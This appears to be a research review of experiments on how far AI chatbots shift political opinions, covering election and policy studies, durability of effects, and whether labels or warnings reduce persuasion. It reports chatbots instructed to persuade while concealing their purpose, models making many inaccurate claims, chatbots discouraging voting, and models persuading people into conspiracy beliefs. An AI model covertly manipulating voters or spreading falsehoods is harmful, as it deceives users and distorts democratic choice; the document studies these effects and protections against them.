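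This estimate compares each person's immediate change with their later change, and random error in survey answers can inflate it. Suppose a voter's settled view is 60, but she carelessly answers 55 before the conversation, then 60 after it and 60 again a month later. The chatbot has had no effect on her, yet her answers look like five points of persuasion that lasted in full. Lin and colleagues adjust for people's first answers, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the second answer still contains information about a person's settled view that the first one missed. They defend the method with simulations in which every change between the first two answers is a real effect of the conversation.

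Directly comparing the two groups at the second survey avoids this error. By that measure, the difference in preference was about a quarter of its original size, or less than one point, and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Lin and colleagues reply that this comparison is too weak to detect a small remaining effect. In their simulations, it did so in only 41% of scenarios.

The later answers on vote choice are also mixed. People who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were still three percentage points more likely to choose Harris, but the two groups were equally likely to choose Trump. The effect probably shrank a great deal within six weeks, but it is unclear whether a third of it remained or almost none. Lin and colleagues followed up only the American participants, so nobody knows whether the larger effects in Canada and Poland lasted better.

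### Does polarisation explain the small American effect?

Half of the Americans talked about personality, while all the Canadians and Poles talked about policy, so a fair comparison uses only the American policy conversations. The contrast for those conversations is 3.8 points, with an interval of roughly 2.6 to 5.0. The effects in Canada and Poland were about two and a half times as large, and the intervals don't overlap. Including the American personality conversations raises the ratio to more than three. Canadians whose chatbot wasn't allowed to use facts moved about as much as Americans who heard facts about policy.

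Polarisation is an obvious explanation, and the stability of people's answers seems to support it. People's starting preferences explained about 94% of the variation in their final preferences in the American experiment, and about 79% in Canada and Poland.

Part of that difference is a statistical effect of how widely spread people's starting answers were. If everyone starts at either 0 or 100, starting answers still predict final ones almost perfectly after random shifts of ten points, but if everyone starts between 40 and 60, the same shifts make them a much weaker predictor. Americans were more widely divided at the start, so their starting preferences would have explained more of the variation in their final ones even if individual answers had been just as changeable as elsewhere.

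The published regressions allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Among people with the same starting preference and assigned conversation, final answers varied by about 11 points in the United States and 17 in the other two countries. If the American figure had also been 17, starting preferences would have explained about 85% of the variation in American final answers. The wider division therefore accounts for less than half of the gap between 79% and 94%, and the rest reflects greater stability in Americans' answers.

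Stable answers don't prove that polarisation prevented persuasion. Many Americans were at the very ends of the scale, where answers change less. Also, if chatbots persuade some people a lot and others very little, starting preferences predict final ones less well. The lower figures in Canada and Poland may therefore be partly a result of the greater persuasion there, rather than an explanation for it.

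The American chatbots had no detectable effect on feelings towards Democrats or Republicans, even though they slightly changed preferences between the candidates. In Canada, people who had talked with the pro-Carney chatbot felt 2.2 points warmer towards the Liberals and 3.9 points cooler towards the Conservatives than people who had talked with the other chatbot. This is consistent with party loyalties being more firmly fixed in the United States, but the larger effect on candidate preferences in Canada could also explain the larger change in feelings about the parties.

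In their replies to the referees, Lin and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the smaller American effect: voters had already heard more about the candidates, the race had only two main parties, and the chatbots may have sent mixed messages. The third came from Vargiu and Nai, who noticed that the American chatbot asked opponents to prefer its candidate while telling them not to vote. In one conversation about the Supreme Court, the pro-Trump chatbot offered to explain both why Trump suited the voter's concerns and why the vote might make little difference. Such mixed messages could easily make a chatbot less convincing, but Lin and colleagues didn't test the American chatbot without the discouragement from voting, so we don't know how much it reduced the effect.

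The number of parties is a weaker explanation. Lin and colleagues asked people how they would vote in the first round of the Polish election and in a run-off between Trzaskowski and Nawrocki. The chatbots had larger effects on the run-off choice, moving support for Trzaskowski by 11.4 percentage points and for Nawrocki by 13.3. Having only two candidates is evidently not enough to make voters resistant. But a Polish run-off includes people whose favourite has been eliminated and who have no strong tie to either finalist, and the American race had few such voters.

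Prior information is a more plausible explanation. Trump had been a national political figure for nine years, while Carney had led his party for less than two months when Canada voted. This also fits Broockman and Kalla's finding that messages about Biden changed opinions more than messages about Trump. However, each of Lin and colleagues' chatbots could discuss both candidates, so we can't tell from their results whether information about the less familiar one was more persuasive. In an exploratory analysis, they found smaller effects among people who were more involved in politics. Those people probably know more and care more, so the finding fits both saturation and attitude strength.

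Several other differences between the experiments seem unlikely to account for the gap:

| Difference | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI model | With only the GPT models from OpenAI, the contrast was still 11.0 points in Canada and 7.6 in Poland |
| Interest in politics | Average scores were similar, at 61 out of 100 in the United States, 59 in Canada and 64 in Poland |
| Trust in AI | The average was 54 in the United States, between Canada's 42 and Poland's 58 |
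| Effort in the conversation | Americans' first messages averaged about 32 words, compared with 24 in Canada and 15 in Poland |

Timing doesn't explain the difference either. The Americans took part at least two months before their election. The Canadian experiment apparently took place in the last days of the campaign, since a referee's report written before it is dated 17 April 2025 and Canada voted on 28 April. Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact works better early than late, which would predict a larger effect in the United States.

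The samples may still have differed in ways these averages don't capture, such as how often people had taken part in similar surveys. Even with matched samples, three countries are too few to separate the effect of polarisation from the effects of familiarity with the candidates, the party system and other national differences. Polarisation may well have contributed to the small American effect, but Americans shifted much more on the Massachusetts ballot measure, so they are not hard to persuade on everything.

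## Experiments with AI conversations about policy issues

In 2024 Massachusetts held a referendum on Question 4, a proposal to legalise and regulate psychedelic drugs. Lin and colleagues explained the proposal to 501 people, who rated it from 0 (strongly no) to 100 (strongly yes) and wrote about where their view came from, such as personal experience, research or the news. People with strong views then talked either with a chatbot that argued the opposite side or with a neutral one. Everyone else talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for yes or no.

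| Starting rating | Groups compared | Difference in final rating | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | "Yes" chatbot against neutral conversation | +14.8 | 6.0 to 23.7 |
| 20 to 80 | "Yes" chatbot against "no" chatbot | +22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 |
| Above 80 | "No" chatbot against neutral conversation | −5.6 | −8.9 to −2.3 |

For people in the middle, the difference is between those whose chatbot argued for one side and those whose chatbot argued for the other, so it is equivalent to about 11 points in each direction. Averaged over all three groups, a conversation moved people just under 10 points towards the chatbot's side.

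The corresponding figure for the presidential race is 1.4 points, partly because many voters heard the case for their own candidate. Trump supporters who heard the case for Harris moved almost four points, only a little less than the 5.6 points for strong supporters of Question 4. Most of the gap comes from the other two groups. People who started between 20 and 80 made up 39% of the ballot sample, whereas most voters in the presidential experiment started near one end of the scale.

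Strong opponents of Question 4 moved more than twice as far as strong supporters, although the difference is just within the margin of error. If the difference is real, extreme ratings can't explain it, because both groups had them. One possible explanation, which Lin and colleagues did not test, is that supporters knew more about the subject. Some of them had probably tried the drugs, while some opponents may have been relying on a general dislike of drug use.

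Participants also answered questions about other drug policies, although the conversations were about Question 4. As before, a minus sign in this table means a shift against legalisation.

| Opinion | Strong opponents | People in the middle (two-sided) | Strong supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legalising psychedelics in general | +17.2 | +16.1 | −5.1 |
| Legalising drugs in general | +7.6 | +8.9 | −4.1 |
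| Legalising synthetic drugs | +3.1 | +5.3 | −3.0 |
| Legalising cannabis | −1.3 | +2.6 | +1.7 |

None of the cannabis results is statistically significant. People had heard a case about psychedelics, so the table doesn't show what would happen if a chatbot argued about cannabis directly. It is better evidence that persuasion on one policy spreads only to closely related policies than that familiar policies resist persuasion. Cannabis is far more familiar than psychedelics, but opinions on synthetic drugs, which are not especially familiar, moved only slightly more than opinions on cannabis.

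### An average over 707 issues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on how far AI conversations typically move people's views on policy. It reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and a politically balanced set of 707 policy stances. Participants rated their agreement with a stance from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. Conversations averaged nine minutes and seven exchanges. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

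The conversations moved people by 9.4 points on average, or 15.2 among those who had initially disagreed. Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message by one of the same models. OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points with a message and about 9 with a conversation, and the larger GPT-4.5 moved them by 6.9 with a message and 10.5 with a conversation. A short text on a policy therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

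A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, close to the one-third that Lin and colleagues estimated for the presidential race. The evidence so far therefore gives little reason to think that changed opinions on policies last much longer than changed preferences between candidates, and the main difference is in how far people move initially.

Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly assigned the model in each conversation one of eight strategies, including a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Concentrating on facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Two strategies did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Moral arguments had worked well in Luttrell's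 experiments on people whose attitudes had a strong moral basis, but most people probably don't have such attitudes on most of the 707 issues. People may also find sympathy less convincing from a machine than from a person.

Strategies that led a model to make more factual claims were generally more persuasive, and each additional claim corresponded to about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. When told to concentrate on facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. However, telling one model to use fabricated information made its claims slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. Inaccuracy therefore looks like a side effect of making many claims quickly.

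Chen and colleagues gave newer models the same instruction to concentrate on facts, and found that it did not make them more persuasive overall. It made Anthropic's Claude somewhat more persuasive, but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from about 20 percentage points to 11. They also had a model rate how much each conversation used different techniques. People who were given more evidence and numbers did not change their views more than others, while those whom the chatbot urged to act, for example by signing a petition, changed theirs much more. This last result is hard to interpret, because a chatbot may suggest a petition only after someone has started to agree.

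The two findings could both be right if facts have diminishing returns. Making ten claims in a conversation instead of five could make a model much more persuasive, but a model that already makes dozens may gain little from adding more, and concentrating on facts may make it less persuasive in other ways.

### Prior knowledge and starting views

A later project varied the number of claims more directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders on ten British policy stances. The humans included members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. All of them typed to strangers, who weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The effects below are in points on a 0–100 scale, relative to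 people who had a non-political conversation.

| Persuader | Effect |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The debaters could earn performance bonuses of up to £1,000 and were paid to research the issues in advance. Their coaching involved practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims, but the gain in persuasiveness was within the margin of error.

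In another condition, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. This supports the idea that AI persuades by supplying a lot of information, although these limits may have changed other things about the conversations. Across the kinds of persuader, the effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. This fits with diminishing returns, since going from 12 claims to 24 would add about as much as going from 24 to 48.

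If information is what persuades, AI's advantage over human persuaders should be smaller among people who already know the subject, as the Bayesian account predicts. The advantage was slightly smaller but still substantial, at 5.4 points among people at the 75th percentile of prior knowledge compared with 7.0 points among those at the 25th. These figures compare AI with human persuaders rather than measuring AI's full effect, so they show how much a more informative persuader adds.

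Other studies found the opposite effect of knowledge. In Stagnaro and colleagues' election-security experiment, more knowledgeable people changed their views more, and Velez and Liu found the same for arguments against people's positions on the issues they considered most important. General political knowledge may help people follow an argument, while knowledge of the specific issue may leave them with less to learn. Studies that measure only one of the two could therefore easily reach opposite conclusions.

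Starting views mattered more. AI's advantage was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points among those at the 75th, partly because people who already agreed had less room to move. Of those who initially opposed a stance, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the kind of persuader. Some people would have switched sides anyway because survey answers fluctuate, but that should affect the AI and human groups about equally.

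AI was also more persuasive on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. This range overstates the real differences between issues, because chance alone would produce some spread among ten estimates. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 characteristics of the people being persuaded, including political and psychological ones, changed the size of AI's advantage. Only starting attitude and knowledge of the issue clearly did.

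AI might persuade people by sending long messages so quickly that they have no time to think of objections. If so, its effect should fade faster than a human persuader's once they have had time to reflect. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later (ten for most). Most of the effect had gone in both cases, but AI had kept at least as large a share, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4.

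The professional canvassers in the British experiment moved opinion on policies by 6.9 points by typing to strangers, while canvassers in American general elections moved votes by close to zero. Most of those in the British experiment had held thousands of doorstep conversations, as Working America's canvassers had. The 6.9-point figure comes from answers given straight after the conversation, so it is larger than a field experiment would find. Even so, people can shift policy opinions by several points without AI.

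### Polarised policies

If polarisation is what makes people hard to persuade, messages on polarised policies should have little effect. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025) reports an early test, which used written messages rather than conversations. In late 2022, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues had GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 argue for six policies and showed the messages to 4,829 Americans.

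| Policy | Effect on support (0–100) | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on smoking in public places | 3.6 | 1.9 to 5.3 |
| Ban on assault weapons | 1.8 | 0.7 to 2.9 |
| Carbon tax, child tax credit, parental leave or automatic voter registration | 3.2 | 2.3 to 4.0 |

The AI messages had their smallest effect on assault weapons, the policy that Bai and colleagues describe as highly polarised. Messages by human writers also had a smaller effect on assault weapons (2.4 points) than on smoking (3.4 points). Both gaps are in the direction expected if polarisation weakens persuasion, but the gap for the AI messages is within the margin of error.

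The same experiments offer some support for motivated reasoning. Combining the results on smoking and assault weapons, Bai and colleagues found that the AI's messages persuaded strong Democrats about five points more than strong Republicans. The messages also worked better on people who already supported the policy, the reverse of what happened in the conversations. People can skim past an unwelcome message, but a chatbot can respond to their particular objections. These analyses were exploratory, however, and prior support for the policy made no difference to the effect of the human-written messages.

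Chen and colleagues' experiments seem to contradict the rule that opinions move less on polarised issues. Their chatbots increased support for cheaper college tuition for immigrants without legal status by 20 percentage points, and increased opposition to raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour by 14 points. The effect was larger on immigration, even though it is the more charged subject in American politics.

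One of the published conversations shows how such a shift can happen. The participant opposed cheaper tuition because of its cost and because colleges have limited places. The chatbot replied that graduates would pay more tax and that many colleges had unfilled places. The participant accepted the long-term benefits but said the immediate problems remained, so the chatbot addressed those too. A typical participant wrote 68 words in the whole conversation and read more than 600.

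The six-point difference between the issues comes partly from how Chen and colleagues counted answers. Before the conversations, support averaged 4.2 on a five-point scale for the $15 wage and 2.8 for the tuition policy. Only answers on the chatbot's side of neutral counted, and on average people had to move further to reach that side on the minimum wage. On the full scale, the two effects were 0.57 and 0.52 of a step, or about 14 and 13 points out of 100, a difference within the margin of error.

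Another problem is that the chatbots argued for the liberal side on immigration and the conservative side on wages. Chen and colleagues' second experiment, in November 2025, largely solved this. Another 6,157 people first stated their position, and those who then talked with a chatbot heard arguments for the opposite side. The table shows the average of the published results for four models, converted from a five-point scale to points out of 100.

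| Argument and audience | Effect on the scale | Effect on yes-or-no answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| For cheaper tuition, to opponents | 18 | 25 |
| Against cheaper tuition, to supporters | 6 | 7 |
| For a $15 minimum wage, to opponents | 11 | 17 |
| Against a $15 minimum wage, to supporters | 16 | 13 |

Averaged over both directions, people's views moved by about 12 points on tuition and 13 on the minimum wage. Views on the charged issue were about as easy to shift as views on the other.

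Chen and colleagues conclude that chatbots were more persuasive when they argued for a policy, which was the liberal side of both issues. The yes-or-no answers fit that conclusion, but the minimum wage results on the full scale run the other way. On that scale, supporters of the higher wage moved further than opponents, although the estimate for opponents is less precise.

People who supported cheaper tuition were the most resistant, moving only six points. They may see the policy as a matter of fairness to young people, which would make them less open to arguments about cost. They may also have heard the objections before, or the arguments against the policy may be weaker. Chen and colleagues couldn't assign people to be supporters or opponents, so the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. But one side moved three times as far as the other on a single policy, which shows that asking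 how persuadable people are "on immigration" can be too broad a question.

Even on a charged subject, some policies are obscure. Most Americans have a view on immigration, but many have probably never thought about who pays which tuition rate at a state college, and the facts about tax revenue and unfilled places may be new to them. On Zaller's account, people can reject the argument because they know which side they are on, whereas on Bartels's account they should move a long way because they have little information about this policy. Opponents of the policy moved by 18 points, which fits Bartels's account better.

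The AI itself accounts for less of the tuition result than the headline suggests. In the first experiment, a 43-second advocacy video shown to some participants moved opinion almost three-quarters as far as the chatbots did on the full scale, so opinion on this policy was evidently easy to move by conventional means.

### Firm beliefs about facts

People can also be very sure of something because they have never heard a good argument against it. Conspiracy theories are an extreme example. In a 2024 experiment that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand used conversations with AI to reduce belief in conspiracy theories (*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*). The reduction lasted through the two months they followed participants.

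A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, so evidence can directly support or undermine it. A believer may know dozens of details that seem to support the theory without having heard the ordinary explanation for any of them. A chatbot can explain whichever detail the person raises, which a leaflet can't do. The result resembles the one for conservative Republicans who studied election security, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that confident people refuse to change their minds.

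The finding that language models can talk people out of conspiracy theories is weaker evidence about policy opinions, since someone can abandon a false belief and keep the opinion it seemed to support. It also does not show that truth has a special advantage in persuasion. Costello and colleagues have since found that language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

### Policies and candidates on the same scale

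Vargiu and Nai write that AI-driven persuasion "operates on a different scale" from the modest shifts that decide close races, but this is true of only some targets. The table shows the main results converted to one-sided effects, in points out of 100. The candidate figures are based on the assumption that both chatbots in each country were equally persuasive.

| Target | Case that people heard | Effect |
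|---|---|---|
| Harris or Trump | Either side, at random | 1.4 |
| Carney or Poilievre | Either side, at random | 5.0 |
| Trzaskowski or Nawrocki | Either side, at random | 5.0 |
| 707 British policy stances | The assigned stance, whatever their own view | 9.4 |
| Psychedelics ballot measure | The opposite side, or either side for people in the middle | 9.6 |
| Cheaper tuition, second experiment | The opposite side | 12 |
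| $15 minimum wage, second experiment | The opposite side | 13 |
| Ten British policy stances | The assigned stance, whatever their own view | 13.9 |

The 707 stances are the best match for the elections, because in both cases some people heard arguments for a view they already held. On that comparison, people moved about twice as far on an average British policy as on the Canadian and Polish candidates, and more than six times as far as on Harris and Trump. The American race differed more from the other two elections than they did from the policy issues.

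Several differences besides the target could contribute to the gap. The election conversations had three rounds of messages, while those on the 707 stances averaged seven exchanges, so the model could make more claims. The scales differ too. A voter who comes to like Carney more may still prefer Poilievre by nearly as much, whereas someone rating a single policy doesn't have to weigh it against a rival. The experiments also used different models in different countries.

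People committed to a policy can be about as hard to move as voters choosing a leader, which the averages also don't show. Supporters of cheaper tuition and strong supporters of the psychedelics measure each moved about six points when they heard the opposing case. That is close to the average shift between candidates in Canada and Poland, and slightly above the shift among Trump supporters who heard the case for Harris.

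None of the experiments in the table randomly assigned similar people to discuss either a candidate or a policy, with the same model, the same number of messages and comparable scales. Researchers would need to do this to find out how much the target itself matters.

A change of opinion on a policy might also affect votes indirectly. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, people who had read or discussed an AI's arguments became more willing to vote for candidates who shared the position it had argued for. In a real election, the candidate would also have a party, a record and positions on other issues. Lenz found that partisans give individual issues little weight when they vote, which suggests that much of the effect would disappear. A ten-point shift in opinion on a policy therefore doesn't show how many votes a chatbot could win for the candidate who proposes it.

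### How researchers choose issues

The averages also depend on which policies researchers choose. The elite debaters chose the ten British stances by vote, picking those they expected to argue most persuasively. This was a sensible way to give the human persuaders their best chance against AI, and the comparison is fair because all the persuaders used the same stances. But the 13.9-point effect is AI's effect on stances that expert persuaders had selected. It is larger than the 9.4 points for the 707 stances, although better models and the instruction to use facts probably account for some of the difference.

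Other experiments also used policies on which researchers had reason to expect opinions to shift. Chen and colleagues took their minimum wage question from an earlier experiment in which a short advert had moved opinion by about ten percentage points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla chose universal basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to shift. Researchers comparing two models, or a chatbot with a video, need an issue on which at least one of them changes opinions. An experiment on abortion, for example, can't show which of two models is more persuasive if neither changes anyone's mind.

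Because of this practice, researchers know a good deal about which chatbots persuade best on movable policies, but much less about how many policies are movable. Even the average over 707 stances doesn't show how many moved, because it would be about the same if every stance moved by nine points or if half moved by 18 and the rest not at all. A more informative comparison would sort a broad sample of policies by how familiar, partisan and morally charged people find them, using ratings collected before anyone talks with a chatbot.

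Selected issues are the right ones to study for some practical purposes, because a candidate or pressure group can choose what to talk about and will prefer subjects on which people are open to persuasion. Campaigners for or against a ballot measure cannot choose their subject, so the results on Question 4 may be a poor guide to a referendum on abortion or gun control.

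## What happens when the AI is seen as partisan or as trying to persuade

Voters can discount what a party canvasser tells them because the canvasser's allegiance and purpose are obvious. A chatbot's are usually less obvious, and in the American presidential experiment Lin and colleagues told participants that the AI was neutral. Some of AI's persuasive effect may therefore depend on people not seeing it as a political actor, and they may come to see it as one.

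### Do people think AI is neutral?

*How AI sources can increase openness to opposing views* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,061 people on potentially polarising issues. Participants were more receptive to an opposing message when they thought it came from AI rather than a person. They also considered the AI less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading them. In Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Tormala explains that he had expected this because people tend to believe that AI knows a great deal and has no intention of persuading them.

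Live debates provide similar but weaker evidence. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that people who believed their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards that opponent's view. But the researchers did not assign those beliefs, and some people may have decided they were facing an AI because they found the arguments convincing.

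Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found the opposite. They recruited people who believed a conspiracy theory about Covid-19 and had them debate it with a chatbot. Some participants knew that it was an AI, and their belief fell by 7 points out of 100. Others thought they were talking to a journalist, a student or a trainee social worker, and their belief fell by 13 points. People considered the AI less neutral than the supposed human.

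The true difference may be smaller than Ballot and colleagues found. They excluded 87 people who suspected that their human partner was a machine, which may have left the most trusting participants in that group. They also had the chatbot write in a blunter, more human style, which may have seemed odd from an AI. An earlier experiment by Esther Boissin and colleagues used much the same method on conspiracy theories in general and found no difference between the two labels. AI's reputation for neutrality therefore seems to vary with the subject, and perhaps over time.

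Politicians are also starting to attack that reputation. Donald Trump has called AI "woke" and signed an executive order against "woke" AI in the federal government, while prominent Democrats have criticised AI for reproducing prejudice against some social groups. AI companies and their executives are also giving more money to campaigns.

### Telling people that the chatbot favours the other party

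DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested what such attacks might do. In December 2025 and January 2026, they asked Americans about six economic claims that most academic economists reject:

- The federal government should balance its budget as a household does.
- Rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing.
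- Every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen.
- Trade deficits cost the country factories and jobs.
- Tax cuts pay for themselves.
- Buying American products makes the country wealthier.

The claims don't all favour the same party, and 93% of people believed at least one. Each of the 2,144 participants exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT about a claim they believed. ChatGPT had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view without making anything up.

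Before the conversation, a quarter of participants read nothing about bias. Another quarter read that AI can be biased despite its designers' efforts. The other half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, so Republicans read about progressive websites and Democrats about conservative ones. DiGiuseppe and Robison also told half of this last group about Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans learned that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated to Joe Biden's re-election campaign. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Each side also saw a real photograph of him with a politician from the other party.

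Without a warning, agreement with the false claim fell by 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, equivalent to 30 points out of 100. The warning about training data reduced persuasion by 23%, to a fall of 0.93, and the one that also mentioned Altman reduced it by 28%, to a fall of 0.86. Among people who had strongly believed the claim, 34% completely abandoned it without a warning, compared with 22% after the warning that mentioned Altman.

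These percentages may understate how much the warnings reduced persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who agreed with a claim, so part of the drop in every group was probably regression to the mean. If that accounted for 0.3 of the 1.20 points, for example, the stronger warning would have removed 38% of the real effect.

The preprint *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* found that a general warning that AI can be biased had almost no effect on persuasion (0.02 standard deviations, well within the margin of error). Persuasion did weaken when people were told that the AI was biased towards the other party.

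DiGiuseppe and Robison assigned the warnings at random, so the groups should have known the same amount about economics. ChatGPT also had the same instructions in every conversation. Saturation therefore can't explain why the warnings made ChatGPT less persuasive. People must have discounted what it told them because of what they believed about it.

Discounting can be reasonable, since someone following Bayes' rule should also give less weight to a source that leans one way. To see how people had resisted, DiGiuseppe and Robison had another AI model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant argued more and which was more dismissive. People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, but showed little sign of being more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning best, because party loyalty seems to have led people to look for counterarguments.

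DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference in the warnings' effect between strong and weak partisans, or between people who disliked the other party more and less. If loyalty were the cause, the effect should have been largest among the most loyal. The warnings also worked whether or not the false claim was one the participant's own party tends to make. These comparisons are imprecise, but they suggest that many people were simply being careful with a source they had been warned about.

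In Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's experiment, the party leaders' positions did not weaken opposing arguments in this way, perhaps because a leader's disagreement, unlike a warning about bias, doesn't make an argument's source less credible.

Such warnings have a downside when the chatbot is right. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings left more people believing claims that economists reject, and slightly reduced trust in AI chatbots generally.

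### Labelling the AI and disclosing its purpose

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking with an AI. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether telling people this protects them from persuasion. They had 1,500 British adults talk with an OpenAI model that argued for one of 60 policy stances, and framed the conversation as outreach from a campaign.

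One group saw no label. A second saw a card, then a permanent banner, saying that they were talking with an AI. A third saw the same label plus a statement that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. The third group's card also named the stance the chatbot would argue for, quoted from its instructions and disclosed that the chatbot was supposed to hide its purpose.

| Disclosure | Shift towards the chatbot's stance (0–100 scale) |
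|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, persuasive intent and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label on its own had no measurable effect, and the data rule out a reduction of more than about two points. People also learned almost nothing new from the label, because 98% of those who saw no label knew they had talked with a chatbot.

Disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade halved its effect. People who saw the disclosure reported more counterarguing and found the chatbot more manipulative, but were not significantly angrier. They also sent slightly more messages than people who saw no label, so they did not resist by cutting the conversation short, though in a real campaign many people might never start one.

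Many people who saw no disclosure also realised that the AI was trying to persuade them. They averaged about 4.6 out of 7 on questions about whether they had noticed this, and the full disclosure raised the average only to about 5.2. This difference seems small given how much less persuasive the AI became. One possible reason is that people who know the purpose in advance can look for flaws from the first message. Another is that they reacted to the AI being told to hide its purpose, rather than to the purpose itself. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr always disclosed the purpose and the instruction to hide it together, so their experiment can't separate their effects.

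The protection did not clearly vary by issue. Disclosing intent reduced persuasion by an estimated two points or more on all 60 stances. But each stance had only about eight people in each group, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used a method that pulls uncertain estimates towards the overall average. This may make the stances look more alike than they are. A more reliable comparison splits the stances into two halves. Disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.2 points on the less persuadable half and 7.6 points on the more persuadable half.

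Even the less persuadable half of the stances were fairly easy targets. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately chose stances on which AI had already proved persuasive, with shifts of 10 to 21 points in the earlier British experiments on 707 stances. They included stances associated with both the left and the right. Their results show that disclosure works on issues where a chatbot would otherwise persuade, but they don't show what it does on issues where people hardly change their minds.

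### A short warning about AI in general

The people behind a chatbot may lie about its purpose or say nothing, so a general warning could be more useful. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested one in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. Participants then talked with a chatbot about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions, such as whether the country needs more emphasis on traditional family ties. The chatbot argued against their initial view unless they had started near the middle of the scale.

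The warnings reduced persuasion by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%. The general warning reduced it by 1.8 points on housing and by about three points on the other questions. Also telling some participants which side the chatbot would argue for did not detectably reduce persuasion further. General trust in AI did not fall significantly.

Orchinik and Rand found no significant variation between topics, but with fewer than 30 people per topic in each group, they could have missed even large differences. They also caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs than on policies with good arguments on both sides.

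Longer training may also help people resist AI persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model being trained, and AI then persuaded them less. They also rated their understanding of AI more highly, but that improvement did not explain why they were harder to persuade.

Together, these experiments suggest that the content of a warning matters a great deal:

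| What people learned | Reduction in persuasion | Source |
|---|---|---|
| They are talking with an AI | None detected | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
| AI can be biased despite efforts to prevent it | None detected | DiGiuseppe and Robison |
| Its training data favour the other party | 23% | DiGiuseppe and Robison |
| The same, plus its maker's ties to the other party | 28% | DiGiuseppe and Robison |
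| People can prompt AI to persuade or manipulate | 46% | Orchinik and Rand |
| This AI has instructions to change their opinion | About 50% | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |

Warnings about intent reduced persuasion more than warnings about allegiance. But the experiments used different subjects and models, so this ranking is tentative until someone tests all the warnings in one experiment. If it holds, general warnings may be the most practical protection against the undisclosed persuasion studied in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, because nobody running such a chatbot would announce its purpose.

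### Giving the chatbot a party

If people discount a chatbot that seems to favour the other party, a campaign might have it pose as a member of the party they support. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues tried an early version of this with 4,955 Americans in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025). They had GPT-4 write messages in the language of a typical Democrat or Republican, without naming a party. The messages argued for or against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that American elections are rigged.

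Matching the writer's party to the reader's added 1.7 points to the effect of messages in favour of these positions and 0.6 to the effect of messages against them, but neither gain was statistically significant. Matching did help two of the six arguments, adding 4.3 points for the claim that elections are rigged and 3.7 for the case against vaccine mandates. However, readers correctly identified the writer's party only 46% of the time, so this is a weak test of how people respond when they know it.

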